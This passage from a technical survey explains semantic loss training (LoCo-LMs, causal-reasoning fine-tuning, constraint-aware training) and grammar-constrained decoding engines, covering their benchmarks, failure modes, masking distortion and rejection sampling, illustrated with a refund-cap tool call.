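Most of the improvement across all prompts came from the ordinary training, but the penalty nearly halved the rate on toxic prompts. Perplexity was 9% higher than the original GPT-2's, but slightly lower than after training without the penalty.

These figures measure toxicity, which is only loosely related to how often a model writes the listed words. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how often the trained model still wrote one. When they set the probability of the listed words to zero during GPT-2's decoding, without training it with the penalty, 27.9% of prompts still led to a toxic continuation. Adding the same ban to the model trained with the penalty lowered its rate from 9.8% to 9.2%.

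### LoCo-LMs: consistency between answers

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, avoid the problem of long outputs by applying semantic loss to yes-or-no answers. Each variable in the formula is a statement. To get a statement's probability, they ask the model a question such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and take the probability that the next token is "yes". For a rule about two statements, they ask two questions, and the circuit uses the two probabilities to compute the probability that the rule holds. They call the resulting models LoCo-LMs, for "logically consistent".

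Suppose the model gives "an albatross is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "an albatross can fly" 0.6. The rule "if it is a bird, it can fly" fails with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the loss is −log 0.64 = 0.446. The rule has the same form as the shop's ¬R ∨ G, and the model can lower the loss in the same undesirable way, here by giving "an albatross is a bird" a lower probability. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), an earlier version of the work, therefore adds the known fact that an albatross is a bird to the formula. Both statements must then be true, so the loss becomes −log(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.616, the ordinary training loss for two questions whose correct answer is "yes". Here the rule supplies the second answer, which need not be in the training data.

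The method treats the model's answers as independent. This assumption holds if the model answers each question in a separate conversation, and the satisfaction probability is then exact for the questions asked. That probability doesn't cover what the model writes about albatrosses in an essay, or in an answer that follows an earlier one in the same conversation.

The first experiments used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, and BeliefBank, a collection of facts and rules about animals, plants and objects. The training set has 1,072 facts about seven entities, and the test set has 12,636 facts about 85 others. Calanzone and colleagues trained the model on the rules and the facts that serve as premises, and held back the facts that occur only as conclusions. Consistency is the share of rules the model obeys among those whose premise it accepts, and factuality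 is an F1 score.

| Training | Factuality, training entities | Consistency, training entities | Factuality, new entities | Consistency, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ordinary loss, premises only | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| semantic loss, premises and rules | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| ordinary loss, 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
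| semantic loss, 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Ordinary training on the premises failed because about 90% of the facts are false, and the model learned to call nearly everything false. Training with semantic loss did far better, but it also gave the model the rules, which supplied the answers to many of the held-back questions. Ordinary training did equally well once it included 75% of all the facts. The advantage of semantic loss is therefore clearest when facts are scarce. With 5% of the facts, consistency on new entities was 0.92 with semantic loss and 0.82 with the ordinary loss.

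ConCoRD, a system that leaves the model unchanged and uses a logic solver to correct conflicting answers, scored 0.91 on both measures for new entities. It took about 50% longer to answer the questions (3,669 seconds versus 2,405) because the solver has to run each time.

Calanzone and colleagues then trained two larger models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the loss covered only implications. A combined version also required the model to accept either a statement or its negation, but not both. Each table cell gives the score on the training entities, then on new ones.

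| Model | Factuality | Obeys implications | Consistent about negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.33 / 0.34 |
| with implication loss | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| with combined loss | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.42 |
| with combined loss | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.80 |

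The model trained only on implications obeyed almost all of them, but it nearly always gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. On EntailmentBank, a set of chained arguments from school science, it answered "yes" to 2,557 of 2,635 statements and neither "yes" nor "no" to the other 78. It still got a consistency score of 0.98, because a model that agrees with everything can't break an implication.

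The combined loss fixed much of this and kept most of its gains on new entities, but the Llama 2 model still contradicted itself on 18% of the statements about those entities. Its gains also transferred unevenly to other material. On EntailmentBank, it scored 0.69 on one-step arguments, below the untrained model's 0.87, and 0.69 on arguments of up to five steps, above the untrained model's 0.63.

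With the combined loss, Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 52.30 to 62.23, much less than the 116.85 it reached after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3.1's reported perplexity is 78.22 both before and after training. It would be surprising for perplexity to stay the same to two decimals after the weights had changed, so the Llama 2 figures are a better guide to how much the training raises perplexity.

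The method also depends on correct rules. A developer who trains a model on "birds can fly" teaches it that penguins can.

### A study of causal reasoning

*On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (Deshmukh and Gupta, May 2026) reports that semantic loss can prevent what they call collapse, in which a model gives the same answer to more than 95% of questions. They tested Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, on two tasks with 50,000 training examples each. In the transitivity task, the model reads sentences such as "A causes B. B causes C." and decides whether A causes C. In the d-separation task, it decides whether knowing certain variables blocks every path of influence between two others.

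After ordinary fine-tuning, the model trained on transitivity answered "yes" to every question in all five test sets, and the model trained on d-separation almost always answered "no". Deshmukh and Gupta then added a second term to the loss and raised its weight steadily from 0.05 to 0.30 during training. This term is the negative log probability of "yes" if the graph contains the relevant path, and of "no" otherwise. The table shows average accuracy on the five test sets, and accuracy on 1,000 harder questions with irrelevant variables, broken chains or longer chains.

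| Model | Five test sets | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| transitivity, ordinary loss | 27.7% | 70.8% |
| transitivity, with added term | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| d-separation, ordinary loss | 73.9% | 43.0% |
| d-separation, with added term | 68.6% | 67.8% |

Deshmukh and Gupta's results give little support to their conclusion that semantic loss is essential for stable causal reasoning. With semantic loss added, the transitivity model was only 0.3 points better on the five test sets than the model before any fine-tuning. On the harder questions, it did slightly worse than the model that always answered "yes", which was correct on 708 of the 1,000.

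The study's best result, a rise in accuracy from 2.0% to 97.9% on graphs with many branches, came from answering "no" to almost every question. "No" was correct for 9,804 of the 10,000 questions, so a model that always said "no" would have scored 98.0%. The trained model said "no" 9,983 times and found one of the 196 cases where the answer was "yes". By the study's own threshold, it had collapsed on this test set.

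The added term also repeats the ordinary loss for the correct answer, because the term and the training labels come from the same search for a path in the graph. As the formulas stand, adding it multiplies the loss by a factor that grows from 1.05 to 1.30. The optimizer, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels such a factor, so the difference between the runs must have another cause, such as chance or a detail of the code. The weight schedule doesn't explain it well either, since an earlier run with a fixed weight of 0.1 scored 81.8%, higher than the final version. Deshmukh and Gupta preferred the schedule because that run was weak on branching graphs.

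### Few uses on larger models

Few researchers have trained larger language models with semantic loss, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama is small by 2026 standards. Some recent work uses the same mathematics for other purposes. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the local distribution around a sample to steer a model while it writes, without training. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses satisfaction probabilities to test models and leaves training with such losses at scale to future work.

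Their tests suggest that pretrained models have trouble with negation and implication. They asked twelve models with up to 14 billion parameters to complete statements and their negations, and no model beat chance on more than 23.1% of the examples. Larger models were often worse at implications. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of implication examples on which a model beat chance fell from 79.7% at 270 million parameters to 45.2% at 12 billion.

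Richardson and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that semantic loss could replace ordinary training. The usual loss for a text of n tokens is a semantic loss for the formula "the first token is acceptable, and the second, and so on". Only one of the 2ⁿ truth assignments satisfies that formula, so it carries n bits of information. An implication excludes only one case in four, so it carries 0.415 bits. They suggest that logical constraints may be more useful for identifying which training examples a model needs.

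Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, goes further and proposes to remove the constraint from training when a decoder will enforce it anyway. Suppose a program can continue with the variable x, y or z, where x is correct, y is permitted and z is undefined. A model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The ordinary loss is −log 0.3 = 1.204, and Kim splits it into two parts:

−log 0.3 = −log 0.6 + −log (0.3 / 0.6) = 0.511 + 0.693

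The 0.511 is a semantic loss for a single step, because 0.6 is the total probability of the permitted tokens. The 0.693 measures how well the model chooses among those tokens. Kim trains only on the 0.693 term, so the model can leave any amount of probability on z as long as the decoder removes it.

The model then has less to learn. Kim proves that if the permitted tokens can be any m from a pool of at least 2m + 1, the vector the model uses to compute next-token probabilities needs at least 2m numbers under the ordinary loss, but only m − 1 under the reduced one. In a synthetic test with 12 permitted variables out of 61, these minimums are 24 and 11. With 11 numbers, the reduced loss came within 0.0004 of its best possible value. Even with 64 numbers, the ordinary loss was still 0.054 above its best value, and masking the invalid variables afterward did not close the gap between the two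 models.

So far this result comes only from tiny transformers and an invented language. Nothing in this training discourages invalid tokens, so the model's compliance depends entirely on the decoder.

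## Grammar-constrained decoding

A decoder that removes every invalid token, as Kim's training method requires, must determine at each step which tokens can still lead to a valid output. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program called a decoding engine computes this from the constraint and the text generated so far. Widely used engines include Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance, which run inside the servers that host language models.

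### One generation step

Each step of generation has six parts:

1. The engine holds a parser state, which records how far the text so far has progressed through the constraint.
2. From this state it computes the set of allowed tokens, those after which a valid output is still possible.
3. It writes the set as a mask, a list with one yes or no for every token in the vocabulary.
4. The sampler sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and divides the other probabilities by their sum.
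5. The sampler draws a token.
6. The engine feeds the token's characters to the parser, which moves to its next state.

In symbols, an allowed token v gets the probability

q(v | text so far) = p(v | text so far) / Σ (over allowed tokens w) p(w | text so far)

and every other token gets zero. The special token that ends the output is allowed only if the text is already valid as it stands.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes this loop for any language model and any way of choosing tokens, as long as the decoder can access the model's next-token probabilities. OpenAI's interface didn't provide them at the time, so outside developers could not apply the method to its models. OpenAI built the method into the interface in August 2024.

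Drawing a token, checking it, and drawing again if it fails is simpler than computing a mask but slower, according to LLGuidance's developers. The model cannot start on the next token until a valid one is found, and in the worst case the search runs through the whole vocabulary. A mask depends only on the text so far, so the CPU can compute it while the GPU is still computing the probabilities.

### The refund cap, token by token

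The automaton for the refund cap accepted whole amounts from 1 to 100. Suppose the shop also lets the model write 0, to record that it declined a refund. JSON forbids further digits after a leading zero, so 0 can lead straight to state D, where the number has to end. With a closing brace added, the automaton covers the rest of the call:

| State | Digits read so far | Moves on the next character |
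|---|---|---|
| S | none | 0 → D; 1 → A; 2–9 → B |
| A | 1 | 0 → C; 1–9 → D; } → F |
| B | one digit from 2 to 9 | 0–9 → D; } → F |
| C | 10 | 0 → D; } → F |
| D | 0, 100, or any two-digit number except 10 | } → F |
| F | the call is complete | none; only the end token may follow |

The automaton reads characters, but the model writes tokens, which can contain several characters. To test a token, the engine runs its characters through the automaton, starting from the current state. The token passes if every character has a move. This check is enough because F can be reached from every state in the table.

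Suppose the model has written `{"action": "refund", "order": 4417, "amount": ` and the automaton is in state S. The model divides its probability among five tokens:

| Token | Path | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `250` | S → B → D → no move | 0.50 | 0 |
| `80` | S → B → D | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `"` | no move | 0.10 | 0 |
| `100` | S → A → C → D | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| `8` | S → B | 0.02 | 0.05 |

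The three allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.40, so the sampler divides each token's probability by 0.40. If it draws `80`, the automaton moves to state D, where the closing brace is the only character allowed. The brace then gets probability 1, however low a probability the model assigned it. The end token likewise gets probability 1 in state F.

The engine rejects the token `250` at its third digit. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, `2` and `5` both pass and the engine blocks only the final `0`, so the model has to close the call with a refund of 25 dollars. The cap holds in both cases, but masking changes the probabilities of the valid amounts.

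A token can also span two parts of a grammar. In an example from the makers of LLGuidance, a Llama tokenizer splits `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens. One of them is `":"`, which closes a field name, adds the colon and opens the value. The same text can also be split in several ways. For example, 80 can be the single token `80`, or `8` followed by `0`. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* ran the tokenizer on the grammar's strings, which fixes one split for each string and makes the result depend on the tokenizer. Testing tokens character by character, as above, handles every split.

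### Stacks for nested structure

Parsing lists within lists requires a stack, a memory in which only the most recent entry is accessible. When the parser enters a list, it adds an entry that records where to continue afterward, and it removes that entry when the list closes.

After `[80, [20, 45` the stack holds two entries, so the token `]]` is allowed and closes both lists. After `[80` the stack holds one entry, so only a single `]` is allowed. The model has just finished an amount inside a list in both cases, so its position in the grammar is the same and only the stack differs. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives nesting as the reason for using grammars instead of finite automata. Its example is a web page whose elements can contain more elements of the same kind.

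Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that a grammar's stack machine accepts exactly the strings that the grammar generates, and that two grammars for the same set of strings always produce the same masks. But the work needed to compute those masks can differ greatly. For the set of all strings of the letters a and b, a grammar that adds one letter at a time needs a constant amount of work per letter. Another grammar for the same set builds long strings by joining any two shorter ones. With that grammar, an engine that keeps every possible parse has to add t(t − 1)/2 alternatives at letter t, or 4,950 at the hundredth letter.

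### How engines keep up with the model

LLGuidance's developers say a decoder has between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds to compute each mask, depending on the model, the processor and the number of simultaneous requests. For Llama 3.1, it has to test about 128,000 tokens in that time. *XGrammar* (2024) points out that nested structures have too many possible stacks to compute all masks in advance.

Outlines avoids stacks by turning a JSON schema into a finite automaton. It computes the mask for every state before generation starts, so each step needs only a lookup. This preparation is slow, taking a median of 3.5 seconds for simple function calls and 8.1 seconds for medium-sized schemas from GitHub in the tests in *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). The developers of vLLM, a widely used server for language models, found that the preparation also held up every other request in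 the same batch.

XGrammar uses a stack and prepares only part of each mask in advance. For every position in the grammar, it sorts the vocabulary into tokens that are always allowed, never allowed, or dependent on the stack. For example, after an amount inside a list, `]` is always allowed, a letter is never allowed, and `]]` depends on the stack. During generation, XGrammar checks only the tokens that depend on the stack, which are usually few.

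llguidance computes each mask when it needs it. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. In state S of the refund automaton, the engine follows the branch for `1` to `10` and `100`, which pass, and to `103`, which fails. On another branch `1e` fails, and the engine skips `1e1` and `1e2` without testing them. (JSON allows `1e2` as a way of writing 100, so the automaton is slightly stricter than the shop's rule.)

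Skipping branches saves little time inside free text, where almost every token is allowed. llguidance therefore prepares masks for large groups of tokens that are usually allowed there and adds each group at once. In its developers' measurements of about two million masks, 44.6% allowed at most 2% of the vocabulary, and another 53.8% allowed more than 85% and used a prepared group. The remaining 1.6% took 24% of the computing time.

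Tool calls make the problem harder because a customer-service model mixes ordinary sentences with calls, and each request may offer different tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves text unconstrained until the model writes a tag such as `<function=get_weather>`, then applies the grammar for that tool. It also stores masks for parts of grammars to reuse them. In a test with 100 requests, each offering 100 tools drawn at random from 1,908, no complete grammar occurred twice, but 79.9% of the parts did.

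With these changes, preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. Complete tool calls took at most 6% longer than unconstrained calls. The developers of llguidance report that preparation takes 2 milliseconds and each mask takes 0.05 milliseconds. Li and colleagues measured llguidance at about 0.25 milliseconds per token in one tool-call format and more than 1 millisecond in another. Each team's tests favor its own engine, but all of these per-token times are short enough for a typical server.

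A constraint can speed up generation. Geng and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on function-call schemas and measured 15.4 milliseconds per token without a constraint and 6.4 with Guidance, the library built on llguidance. When the grammar allows only one continuation, Guidance inserts the text without calling the model. In the refund call, it could do this for all the field names. Outlines and llama.cpp, which runs models and has its own grammar engine, both took about 30 milliseconds per token. The test used versions of these tools from late 2024.

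### Why every finished output is valid

Call a text completable if it is valid or some continuation would make it valid. The guarantee then follows by induction on the number of tokens:

- The empty text is completable if the constraint accepts at least one output.
- If the text so far is completable, it stays completable after the next token, because the mask blocks every token that would change this.
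- The end token is allowed only if the text is already valid.

Every output that stops with the end token is therefore valid. Alpay and Senturk give essentially this proof.

The argument makes no assumption about the model's probabilities, so it also holds for a badly trained model. For the shop, this is the main advantage over training with semantic loss. A customer who keeps rewording a request can change the model's probabilities, but the mask still blocks a $250 refund.

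The proof assumes that the mask is exact and that the output reaches its end token. Real systems can violate both assumptions, and even a valid output may be useless to the program that reads it.

### When no token is allowed

With an exact mask, a text that can still be completed under the grammar always has at least one allowed next token, as long as the vocabulary can spell the continuation. Tokenizers of the kind that llguidance handles can spell any continuation because they include every single byte as a token.

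The mask can still become empty if the engine's test is too simple. Suppose the shop also required amounts to end in 5, and the engine tested the two rules separately. The token `80` passes both tests because it is within the cap and another digit could make the number end in 5. But 80 doesn't end in 5 and 805 is over the cap, so no allowed token remains. A single automaton for both rules would have blocked `80` at the start.

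Many samplers consider only the k most likely tokens, and they should apply the mask before making this cut. If k is 1 and the cut comes first, the only token left in the refund example is `250`, which the mask then removes, leaving no token to choose.

Some schemas have no valid output, such as one that requires an amount of at least 200 and at most 100. A good engine reports this before generation. If the mask later excludes every token, there is no probability left to rescale, and the engine has to stop with an error. The shop then gets no refund call, which is at least safer than an invalid one.

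### When the output doesn't finish

If the shop allows nested lists, a mask that blocks only dead ends lets the model keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit. According to Dang and colleagues, Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's interface all mask this way, so they don't guarantee a complete output within a fixed number of tokens.

The single refund call has no lists, but it can have the same problem. JSON, like an example grammar from the LLGuidance project, permits any number of spaces and line breaks between the parts of an object, so a model can write blanks until it reaches the token limit. The shop could avoid this by fixing the layout and capping the number of digits in an order number. The call then has a maximum length in characters. Every token before the end token adds at least one character, so a token limit above that length is always enough.

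### When the engine and the reading program disagree with the schema

A developer usually writes a JSON schema, and the engine translates it into a grammar. JSON Schema has dozens of keywords, and no major engine supports all of them. An engine can either reject a schema that contains an unsupported keyword or ignore the keyword. If it ignores the keyword that sets a maximum amount, the masks enforce a grammar without a cap. The proof still applies to that grammar, but a refund of 250 dollars counts as valid even if the schema's maximum is lower.

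Even a perfect translation helps only if the program that reads the output accepts the format the schema describes. If the shop updates its payment software to require a currency field but doesn't update the schema, the software will reject every refund call the model writes. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that developers must keep the schema in sync with the data types in the reading program.

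Two programs can also interpret the same schema differently. Under the current JSON Schema standard, programs should ignore the `format` keyword by default, and the validation library that Geng and colleagues used checks formats only if the user enables format checking. A return date written as 2026/05/26 therefore passes when format checking is off and fails when it is on, because the date format requires hyphens.

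### How much of real schemas the engines cover

Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 JSON schemas from GitHub, function-calling data, the Washington Post and other sources to test how serious these gaps are. Each engine had to accept a schema and then produce one output for it, which a separate validator checked. Preparation and generation each had a limit of 40 seconds. The open-source engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, while OpenAI and Gemini used their own, stronger models.

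Each cell of the table gives the percentage of schemas that the engine accepted, followed by the percentage for which it produced a valid output. The GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields (easy), 30 to 100 (medium) or 100 to 500 (hard).

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub easy | GitHub medium | GitHub hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (model only) | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
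| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 | under 1 |

Every engine did well on function calls like the shop's, though the model produced valid output for 90% of those schemas without an engine. The best engine succeeded on only 41% of the hard schemas. OpenAI and Gemini rejected most of the larger schemas but rarely failed on those they accepted.

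A gap between the two numbers doesn't always mean that an engine produced an invalid output. Most of Outlines' failures, for example, were timeouts. The second number can also overstate the engine's performance, since a single valid output may be due more to the model than to the engine.

Of about 10,000 schemas, 1,217 set a minimum or maximum for whole numbers, as the refund cap does. At the end of 2024, Guidance, llama.cpp and XGrammar supported such limits, but Outlines, OpenAI and Gemini did not. All six supported lists of permitted values, so the shop could instead have listed the 101 amounts from 0 to 100.

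To see whether engines were too strict or too loose, Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, which contains valid and invalid examples for each feature of the language. They fed the examples to the engines token by token, without a model. The table counts the feature categories, out of 43, in which an engine made each kind of error at least once:

| Error | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
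|---|---|---|---|---|
| failed to process a schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| too strict: blocked a valid example | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| too loose: allowed an invalid example | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted nearly every schema but left many of the schemas' constraints unenforced. Guidance rejected more schemas but almost never let an invalid example through. For the refund cap, an engine that rejects the schema is safer than one that accepts it without enforcing the limit. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which developed Guidance, so an independent comparison would be useful.

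*Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines* (Picard, 2026) also comes from an interested party, since Picard's company sells dotjson, one of the engines tested. Picard compared dotjson's masks with those of newer versions of llguidance and XGrammar at 431,966 positions in texts for 5,047 of the *JSONSchemaBench* schemas. When one engine allowed a token that another blocked, the engine that allowed it completed the text, and a validator checked the result. If the text was valid, the engine that had blocked the token was wrong.

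| Engine | Schemas it could not process | Tokens wrongly blocked | Tokens wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 424 | 1,470,773 | 429 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 90,877 | 3,417,108 |

The errors are less serious than the totals suggest, because one position can contribute thousands of tokens, many of which a model would almost never write. On average, llguidance wrongly blocked 3.4 tokens per position and XGrammar wrongly allowed 7.9.

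The zeros for dotjson also call for some caution, because the method cannot detect an error that all three engines share. Picard also excluded disagreements that he considered deliberate design choices, such as allowing only ordinary email addresses where the standard permits unusual ones. He excluded 3.4 million such disagreements for dotjson alone, and a different judge might have counted some of them as errors.

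Still, in both comparisons XGrammar tends to be too loose, and llguidance, when it errs, is usually too strict. A developer can catch loose masks by running a validator on the finished output, which for the refund cap means checking one number against the limit. Overly strict masks are harder to notice, because the output doesn't show that the engine blocked valid tokens.

### What providers promise

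In its guide to Structured Outputs, OpenAI promises that a model will "always generate responses that adhere to your supplied JSON Schema". The older JSON mode ensures only well-formed JSON, so a refund call could still have the wrong fields. The guide lists exceptions for Structured Outputs, since the model may refuse a request for safety reasons or the output may reach the token limit before it is complete. Some features of JSON Schema are also unavailable.

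According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement, GPT-4o matched the required schema in 93% of the company's tests after training on complicated schemas. OpenAI therefore added masking, which raised the rate to 100%. Preparing a new schema usually took less than 10 seconds but could take a minute. LLGuidance's developers say that OpenAI had switched to their engine by May 2025 and supported more of JSON Schema as a result. OpenAI's current guide still warns of a delay on the first request with a new schema, though one note limits this to fine-tuned models.

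In 2024, OpenAI's guarantee also excluded parallel function calls, in which the model calls several tools at once. OpenAI advised developers who needed the guarantee to turn these calls off, and added that the values inside a valid object can still be wrong.

Other providers may enforce less of a schema. The *Structured outputs* documentation for Databricks, a cloud platform that offers Claude and other models, lists keywords that the service does not enforce, including `maxLength` and the minimum and maximum number of fields in an object. A developer who needs one of these limits has to check it after generation.

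Software can detect some of the exceptions from the response. OpenAI's interface returns a refusal in a separate field and reports why generation stopped, so the shop can discard a refused or incomplete call before it reaches the payment system. But the response contains no such signal if the model writes 80 dollars when the customer was owed 50.

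## How masking distorts the model's distribution, and how to correct it

The mask itself can also cause a wrong amount, as in the 250-dollar refund that it cut to 25 when each digit was a separate token. Suppose the model starts with `25` with probability 0.5, and writes 80, 50 or 0 with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. After `25`, it would add a 0 with probability 0.99 and close the call with probability 0.01.

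The model issues a 25-dollar refund with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 without the mask and 0.5 with it. Under the target distribution, the probability is 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1%. Every masked call obeys the cap, but half of them refund an amount that the model would almost never have written without the mask.

### The five-bit example

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with exact fractions. A model writes five bits, and all 32 strings are equally likely. Under the constraint, a string that starts with 0 may contain only 0s, so the valid outputs are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1.

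| Output | Model | Target | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The mask allows both values of the first bit, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, the mask blocks 1 at all four remaining steps, so each remaining 0 gets probability 1. The string 00000 therefore receives all of the 1/2 that the model had spread over 16 strings, 15 of them invalid. The target distribution instead spreads the probability of the invalid strings over all 17 valid ones.

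Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 1/2 − 1/17 ≈ 0.44. The error grows with string length. With 20 bits, masking still produces the all-zero string half the time, although that string's target probability is 1 in 524,289.

### The correct rule for the next token

Let h(s) be the future validity of a text s, the probability that the model's finished output will be valid if it continues from s without a mask. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token v, given that the finished output is valid, is

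p(v | s, valid) = p(v | s) × h(s followed by v) / h(s)

The correction multiplies each token's ordinary probability by the ratio of h after the token to h before it, where h is the probability that the model's finished output will be valid. In the five-bit example, h is 17/32 at the start, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The first bit should therefore be 0 with probability 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17, and 1 with probability 16/17.

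Multiplying these probabilities over a whole output gives the target. The h after each token cancels with the h before the next one, which leaves p(y) / h(start). Since h(start) is the satisfaction probability Z, the product is p(y) / Z. Mathematicians call this kind of reweighting a Doob h-transform.

Masking uses the same rule with a much cruder h, replacing the future validity after each token with 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise, then rescaling the probabilities. In the refund example, the future validity is 0.01 after the digit 2 and 1 after the digit 8, but masking replaces both with 1. Alpay and Senturk prove that a masked step is correct exactly when all allowed tokens have the same future validity.

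They also bound the error in a single step. The KL divergence of the masked next-token distribution from the correct one is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest to the lowest future validity among the allowed tokens. For the first of the five bits, this ratio is 16 and the bound is 2.77, while the actual divergence is 0.75.

### How large the distortion gets

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* measures the total variation distance between the masked distribution and the target for the open model Qwen3-8B. The distance was 0.996 on strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep. Without a mask, the model wrote such a string only about once in 10 million attempts, so the mask had to change its output heavily. On small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

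*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect in ordinary text. The researchers asked Mistral 7B to write without a certain vowel and blocked every token that contained it. When the forbidden letter was "a", the model started words such as "investigating" and "computational" but produced "investiging computionl modeles for intelligencen". It also used Cyrillic letters that look like the forbidden one. The mask allowed each token the model chose, but the model had already begun words that it could not finish correctly.

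### Why future validity is hard to compute

Multiplying by the correct h would remove the distortion completely. But Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing it is #P-hard in general, even for the constraint "the output ends at length L". The proof turns any propositional formula into a language model:

1. Take a formula with m variables. The model's first m tokens are fair coin flips between 0 and 1, so they spell out a random assignment of truth values.
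2. At the next step, the model checks whether this assignment satisfies the formula. Checking one assignment is quick, so every next-token probability is easy to compute.
3. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model writes the end token. If not, it writes a filler token and ends one step later.

The output has length m + 1, counting the end token, exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. The probability of ending at that length is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Three of the four assignments satisfy the shop's formula ¬R ∨ G, so the model ends at length 3 with probability 3/4. A program that could quickly compute this probability for every such model could also quickly count the satisfying assignments of every formula.

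A small automaton can check the constraint here by counting to m + 1, so the difficulty comes entirely from the model, whose last step depends on all its earlier output. Pachet and Roy point out that the calculation is tractable if the model, too, carries only a bounded state from step to step, as a hidden Markov model does. The grammar can also make the calculation hard. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* proves #P-hardness for context-free grammars even if the model ignores context and draws every token from the same distribution.

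Exact sampling is hard for the same reason. In the construction, the valid outputs are a formula's satisfying assignments, so drawing a sample means finding a solution to the formula. No known algorithm does that quickly for every formula that has a solution.

### What the proof means for real models

Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, the theorem rules out a general method that is fast and exact for every model and every constraint. It doesn't show that any particular model is hard to condition. The proof uses models built to check formulas, and the theorem concerns how the work grows as those formulas get larger, whereas a shop has only one model and a short tool call to generate.

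The exact calculation is easy for the amount in that call, because only 101 amounts are permitted. The shop's software could have the model score each one, rescale the scores to sum to one, and sample from the resulting distribution. This works whenever the valid continuations are few enough to list.

A developer can also estimate future validity by letting the model finish the text many times and calculating the fraction of results that are valid. With 1,000 continuations, the estimate is usually within a few percentage points, which is accurate enough if the true value is 0.5 but useless if it is one in a million. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* bounds the effect of these errors on a single step. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, and the allowed tokens have an average future validity of H, then the total variation distance between the resulting next-token distribution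 and the correct one is at most δ / (H − δ). For an error of 0.01, the bound is about 0.02 if H is 0.5, but if H is 0.02, the bound is 1, the maximum possible distance.

Language models often miss a required meter by one syllable or produce a near-rhyme, and Pachet and Roy connect this weakness to their theorem. The connection is loose, because writing one valid line is usually much easier than sampling valid lines in the right proportions.

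### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling samples exactly from the target distribution without computing future validity. In the refund example, Z is 0.505, so it takes about two draws on average. The shop could stop after ten failures and pass the request to an employee, which would happen for about 0.09% of requests.

The method needs too many draws to be practical when outputs are long and errors are frequent. Melcer and colleagues consider a model that makes an error at each token with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, a 300-token output is valid 4.9% of the time, so getting a valid one takes about 20 draws on average. Getting a valid 1,000-token output takes about 23,000.

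### Learning from dead ends

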